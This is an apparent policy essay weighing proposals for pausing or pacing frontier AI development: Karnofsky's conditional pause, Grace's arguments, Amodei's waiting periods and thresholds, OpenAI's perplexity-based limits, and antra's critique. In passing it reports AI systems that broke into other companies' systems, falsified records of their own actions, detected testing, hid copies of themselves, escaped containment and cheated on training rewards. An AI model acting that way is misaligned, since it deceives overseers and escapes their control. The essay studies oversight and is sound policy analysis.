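Stopping also leaves the dangerous model in existence. Someone could steal it, and Holden Karnofsky warned in 2023 that a stolen model could become more dangerous later as people found ways to improve it. The lab must also know what to switch off. After OpenAI shut down the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack, the company took six more days to find a version still running. If a model were hiding copies of itself, a search like that could fail.

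Faster research makes each of these conditions harder to meet. Someone who is 80% confident that the labs could stop in time today should be less confident that they could in 2028.

### Karnofsky's conditional pause

A lab can make it easier to stop under pressure by deciding in advance what would make it stop. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky defended responsible scaling policies as a way to do this. He disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president.

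He would have preferred a global pause to conditional promises. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, at between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and on roughly the path they were then following. If everyone had shared his views, governments would have enforced the pause immediately, and it would have covered better algorithms and the chips most useful for training, as well as larger models. Developers would have resumed when they knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and then paused again. He thought this could plausibly go on for decades.

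He was much less sure about a partial pause. If governments banned large training runs but let chips and algorithms keep improving, progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Weak enforcement might leave AI development to the people least worried about it. He thought an American law with broad public support would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He opposed a pause by executive order that the next president would probably cancel.

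Conditional promises could win support from people who thought the dangers were remote, because the promises would require a stop only if the dangers appeared. Karnofsky saw the policies as a first draft for regulation. He thought regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

That case is weaker now, because Anthropic has withdrawn its pledge to pause, in a rewrite that Karnofsky himself led, and Congress has not turned the early policies into law. He had recognised that governments might treat company policies as a substitute for regulation, but thought the risk was fairly low. Without a firm promise or a law, the labs will have to decide under pressure whether to stop, which the policies were supposed to prevent.

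### Grace's case against waiting

Katja Grace has criticised people who want to pause at some point but not yet. They often talk as if society had a limited supply of "pausing credit" and should save it for the most dangerous moment. Grace thinks a pause is at least as likely to add to that credit as to use it up. She argues that a successful pause would prove wrong the many people who oppose one because they think it is impossible, and would create the machinery for the next. She also doesn't want people to try something this important for the first time when everything depends on it.

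She also doubts that anyone can time a stop precisely, because labs would keep advancing while governments argued and inspectors learned their jobs. She says that by the time everyone is confident the models are dangerous, it will be very late to start.

OpenAI's behaviour gives her some support. It paused part of its training in August and imposed a much broader pause in September. But two pauses at one company are very little evidence, and the second followed a new incident.

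Some readers answered Grace with the example of Covid. Countries learned a lot about lockdowns in 2020, but many people came to resent them, which might make the next one harder to impose. One reader thought an early pause was about as likely to reduce the chance of a later one as to increase it. The comparison with lockdowns is only partly fair, because a halt to training would not close schools, but it might cause a stock market crash that voters would remember.

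A government can also prepare for a slowdown without pausing first. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for IFP, Fist and Khan say that the American government should take "low-regret" steps now so that it can slow automated AI research later if the risks prove serious. Preparation would reduce the time Grace expects a pause to take. But it would not give anyone practice at accepting the losses, which are the main reason to doubt that the labs would go through with a pause.

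### What would make Anthropic stop?

Amodei wants to do more than prepare, but he still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". The strength of his three reasons depends on the kind of pause. He fears that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first, but this is a much weaker objection to a pause that China joins. Any pause would mean losing some of AI's benefits, and a long one would mean losing more. His belief that companies can build AI safely is mainly an argument against a permanent ban, because if safe AI is possible but unfinished, taking longer to finish it could be sensible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, and presumes he would not.

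Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. But he could keep that belief after almost any accident. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, so he could blame each failure on carelessness and conclude that more care would prevent the next one. Anthropic could also believe safe AI is possible while training a model that isn't safe.

Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic might not notice if the belief were false is therefore serious. Anthropic could make a stronger promise by naming the evidence in advance. For example, it could commit to stop training more capable models if, after six months of trying, its newest model still attacked real systems in more than 1% of realistic simulations. Outsiders could then argue about whether 1% was the right figure, and embedded evaluators could check the result.

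Amodei wants regulators to be able to stop Anthropic, rather than asking the public to rely on his promise. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have the power to stop or discourage the release of seriously dangerous models. In November, Amodei went further and proposed that regulators also be able to block training and internal use, according to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, an article on the Spanish-language news site Diario TI. This wider power would also cover research prototypes like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

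### A waiting period for new models

Amodei wants the law to impose a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day rule. According to Diario TI, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The proposal is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement while still letting people use AI as a research assistant.

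An example shows how much time this could gain. Suppose the next model takes eight months to build, every later model requires the same amount of work, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The lab keeps using its older models during each wait. The table gives the month in which each model would be ready, counting two weeks as half a month.

| Waiting period | First model | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
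|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 15.5 |
| Two weeks | 8 | 12.25 | 14.5 | 15.75 | 16.5 |
| 60 days | 8 | 13 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| 90 days | 8 | 13.5 | 17 | 19 | 20.5 |

With no wait, the fifth model arrives two weeks after the fourth, and safety researchers have almost no time to study either. A 90-day wait gives them six weeks between those models, lets them use each new model before the people trying to build a stronger one do, and delays the fifth model by five months in total. Anthropic has adopted a two-week wait, which delays the fifth model by only a month.

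These numbers are invented, and real research won't double in speed so regularly. But the example also shows a weakness in the rule, which is that the models keep arriving faster even with a 90-day wait. When the fifth is ready, the lab still can't use the fourth to build new models, so it has two powerful systems that its safety researchers have barely had time to examine. A waiting period slows the feedback from one model to the next, but it doesn't limit how capable the models become.

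A waiting period may at least be easier to check than other speed limits. In his September essay, Amodei compared a limit on self-improvement to SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a lab can measure its rate of self-improvement. Inspectors could check a waiting period without measuring that rate, because they could learn from the lab's records when it finished each model and which models its researchers were using. They would still have to decide which models were "much more capable" and whether a project was really safety work.

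### Thresholds that stop development

Under Amodei's other limit, regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. He prefers this to limiting computing power. A qualified agency would set the levels, and Diario TI notes that his essay proposes no numbers.

The idea is close to what the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts Gan used, calls pacing. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified capability level. The group's plan puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but it now thinks starting with domestic rules may be better.

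Rodriguez likes the logic of such checkpoints, because a lab that quickly proves its model safe loses hardly any time, while one with a serious problem stops for as long as the problem lasts. But somebody has to decide what counts as proof, and the tests are already unreliable. A checkpoint also tends to catch a dangerous model only after it exists and somebody could steal it. A limit on computing power would take effect earlier, but engineers could get round it by using their chips more efficiently.

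A law could combine both kinds of limit by capping computing power for the next training run and requiring a safety demonstration before raising the cap. That would lose some of the flexibility Amodei wants, but it would give the regulator a limit to enforce while scientists worked on better tests.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore want "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

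They also want developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the models. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress in the near term, and says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than itself it wants AI to be.

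Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In one respect this goes further than Amodei's plan, because it accepts that there may be a level of intelligence nobody should build even if alignment works. But they don't define surrender, so OpenAI would apparently judge for itself whether it had kept its word.

The proposal is also much vaguer about enforcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal sets no initial limit, names nobody to check compliance, specifies no penalty and gives governments no specific role. Amodei would leave these decisions to the law, and OpenAI to standards agreed among the labs. Under OpenAI's approach, each lab would depend on its rivals' restraint, which Altman and Brockman themselves say OpenAI cannot currently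 see.

### Is perplexity a good yardstick?

Altman and Brockman want to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which they call their closest approximation of a model's IQ. It measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new token (a word or part of a word), gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its log-perplexity is

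L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. Better predictions give lower values.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce important new mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further surprising abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

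This senior figure at OpenAI proposes a limit that no developer would cross until researchers reached a specific goal, such as finding a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. That would effectively require a coordinated pause. He also thinks AI could bring a sudden series of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and that safety research is unlikely to fully keep pace. He therefore doesn't expect the labs to be able to rely on AI to solve its safety problems in time.

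Perplexity has an advantage over most safety tests because developers can measure it throughout pre-training. A lab could therefore stop a run as it approached the limit instead of waiting for a finished model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better measure than computing power, because much of AI's recent contribution to research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

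Its weaknesses are serious, and Pachocki lists several himself. Labs use different training data and test their models on different texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief makes the same objection and that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove accuracy. OpenAI's figures come from predicting its private code, which outsiders can't see. A regulator could reduce these problems by testing every model on the same secret collection of recent text.

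A common perplexity test would not measure the effects of changes made after pre-training. Letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its score. Reinforcement learning can also change how a model behaves, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. A lab could therefore stay within the perplexity limit and still produce far more capable and less trustworthy agents from the same base model.

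The score also becomes harder to interpret as it falls. Even a perfect model could not predict every word, so the score has a minimum, which nobody knows. If the minimum is 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the remaining avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only 15%. A regulator who treated both steps alike might allow a much bigger advance than intended. Perplexity could help regulators decide when to inspect a model more closely, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

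### Would researchers learn enough from today's models?

Extra time helps only if researchers can use it. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose predicted that a pause would bring another "winter" for alignment research, in which researchers would go back to theories they couldn't test. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on, so they argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leader in that theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed.

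She thought access to large models had changed this. OpenAI and Anthropic turned unruly models into useful assistants using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer.

The history she describes suggests that researchers need capable models. But they would keep their existing models during a pause, so a pause in 2027 would not take them back to 2019. A better version of her argument is that they would eventually learn most of what they could from those models and then need stronger ones, though nobody knows how long that would take.

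One critic of her essay also questioned how much progress the large models had brought on alignment, since human feedback might teach a model to play a nicer character without changing its goals. The critic added that the earlier theorists might have failed simply because alignment is hard, in which case a new generation of polite models would not bring a solution much closer either.

Amodei agrees with Belrose that a pause made little sense in 2023, but thinks extra time would be useful now. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong. But Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the best models of the time. So two people close to Anthropic disagreed about when extra time would become useful.

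Amodei's argument needs a fixed test for when models are strong enough to study, because otherwise someone could say in 2029 that the models of 2026 had been too weak. A reasonable test is whether current models show the failures that researchers want to prevent. Models met this test in 2026, when they broke into other companies' systems, falsified records of their own actions and noticed when people were testing them.

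The labs' recent work also suggests that they can learn from current models quickly. Within about six weeks of its first disclosure, Anthropic had experimented on the models involved and withdrawn its reassuring explanation of their behaviour. During its 11-day pause, OpenAI found and closed several ways for agents to escape. These results make a few extra months look worthwhile, but they mostly concern understanding and containing current models. They don't show that a year of such research would produce methods that still work on much more capable ones.

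### Would the labs spend a pause on safety?

A lab that had to stop training stronger models would still have its chips, its investors and hundreds of researchers who know how to make AI more capable, so it would be tempted to call more of their work "safety". The line between safety and capabilities work can be blurry. Training on human feedback, for example, made models better behaved and also helped turn them into popular products. *We're Not Ready* would have allowed work during a pause on making models harder to misuse, but Karnofsky conceded that it was hard to define exactly what to forbid.

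A rule could discourage labs from disguising capability projects as safety research by requiring them to publish their safety findings, since competitors would then benefit too. Some findings would be too dangerous to publish, so evaluators embedded in the labs would have to check those privately. The rule would also need to cover experiments on small models, which help alignment research but can also lead to better training methods.

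*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, published in August 2026, is an interview with antra, a contributor to the group Anima Labs. Antra thinks AI is developing too fast, but calls the idea of solving alignment during a pause a "pipe dream". The interviewer, who supported a pause, came away more wary of one.

Antra claims that small developers can research new AI methods without much computing power, but that few bother because they expect the frontier labs to get there first. A pause that stopped the frontier labs would remove that reason and make covert research more attractive. Someone who secretly built a powerful model could also benefit from it without revealing it, whereas nuclear weapons are mainly used to threaten others openly. Antra expects cheating within three or four years, and probably sooner.

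This is a good objection to a pause lasting decades, but a weaker one to the extra year or two that Amodei wants, which might be over before much cheating occurred. Small developers would also start well behind the frontier, and the most capable models still need huge data centres that inspectors can find.

Antra also fears that a pause built around keeping humans in charge would push AI systems to treat people as enemies, which could ruin otherwise promising ways to align them. This is speculative, but it is a reason to study how models respond to researchers' restrictions. Antra's conclusion also depends partly on unusual values. Antra sees value in futures where many kinds of mind survive even if humans lose power, while many supporters of a pause want to prevent that loss of power.

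The objection that bears most on the labs is Antra's view that politics would make a pause virtually impossible to end, and that rational actors would foresee this. A lab that never expected to train another frontier model would have little reason to spend money on making the next one safe. It might instead look for loopholes or move its best researchers to a country outside the agreement.

The interviewer concluded that a pause could still create good incentives if people worked out the details in advance. The most useful detail would be a clear condition for restarting, with a date by which an independent body had to judge whether the labs had met it. A lab that wanted to resume would then have a commercial reason to do the safety work well. The lab would also have a reason to lobby for an easier condition, so the labs should not choose the judges.
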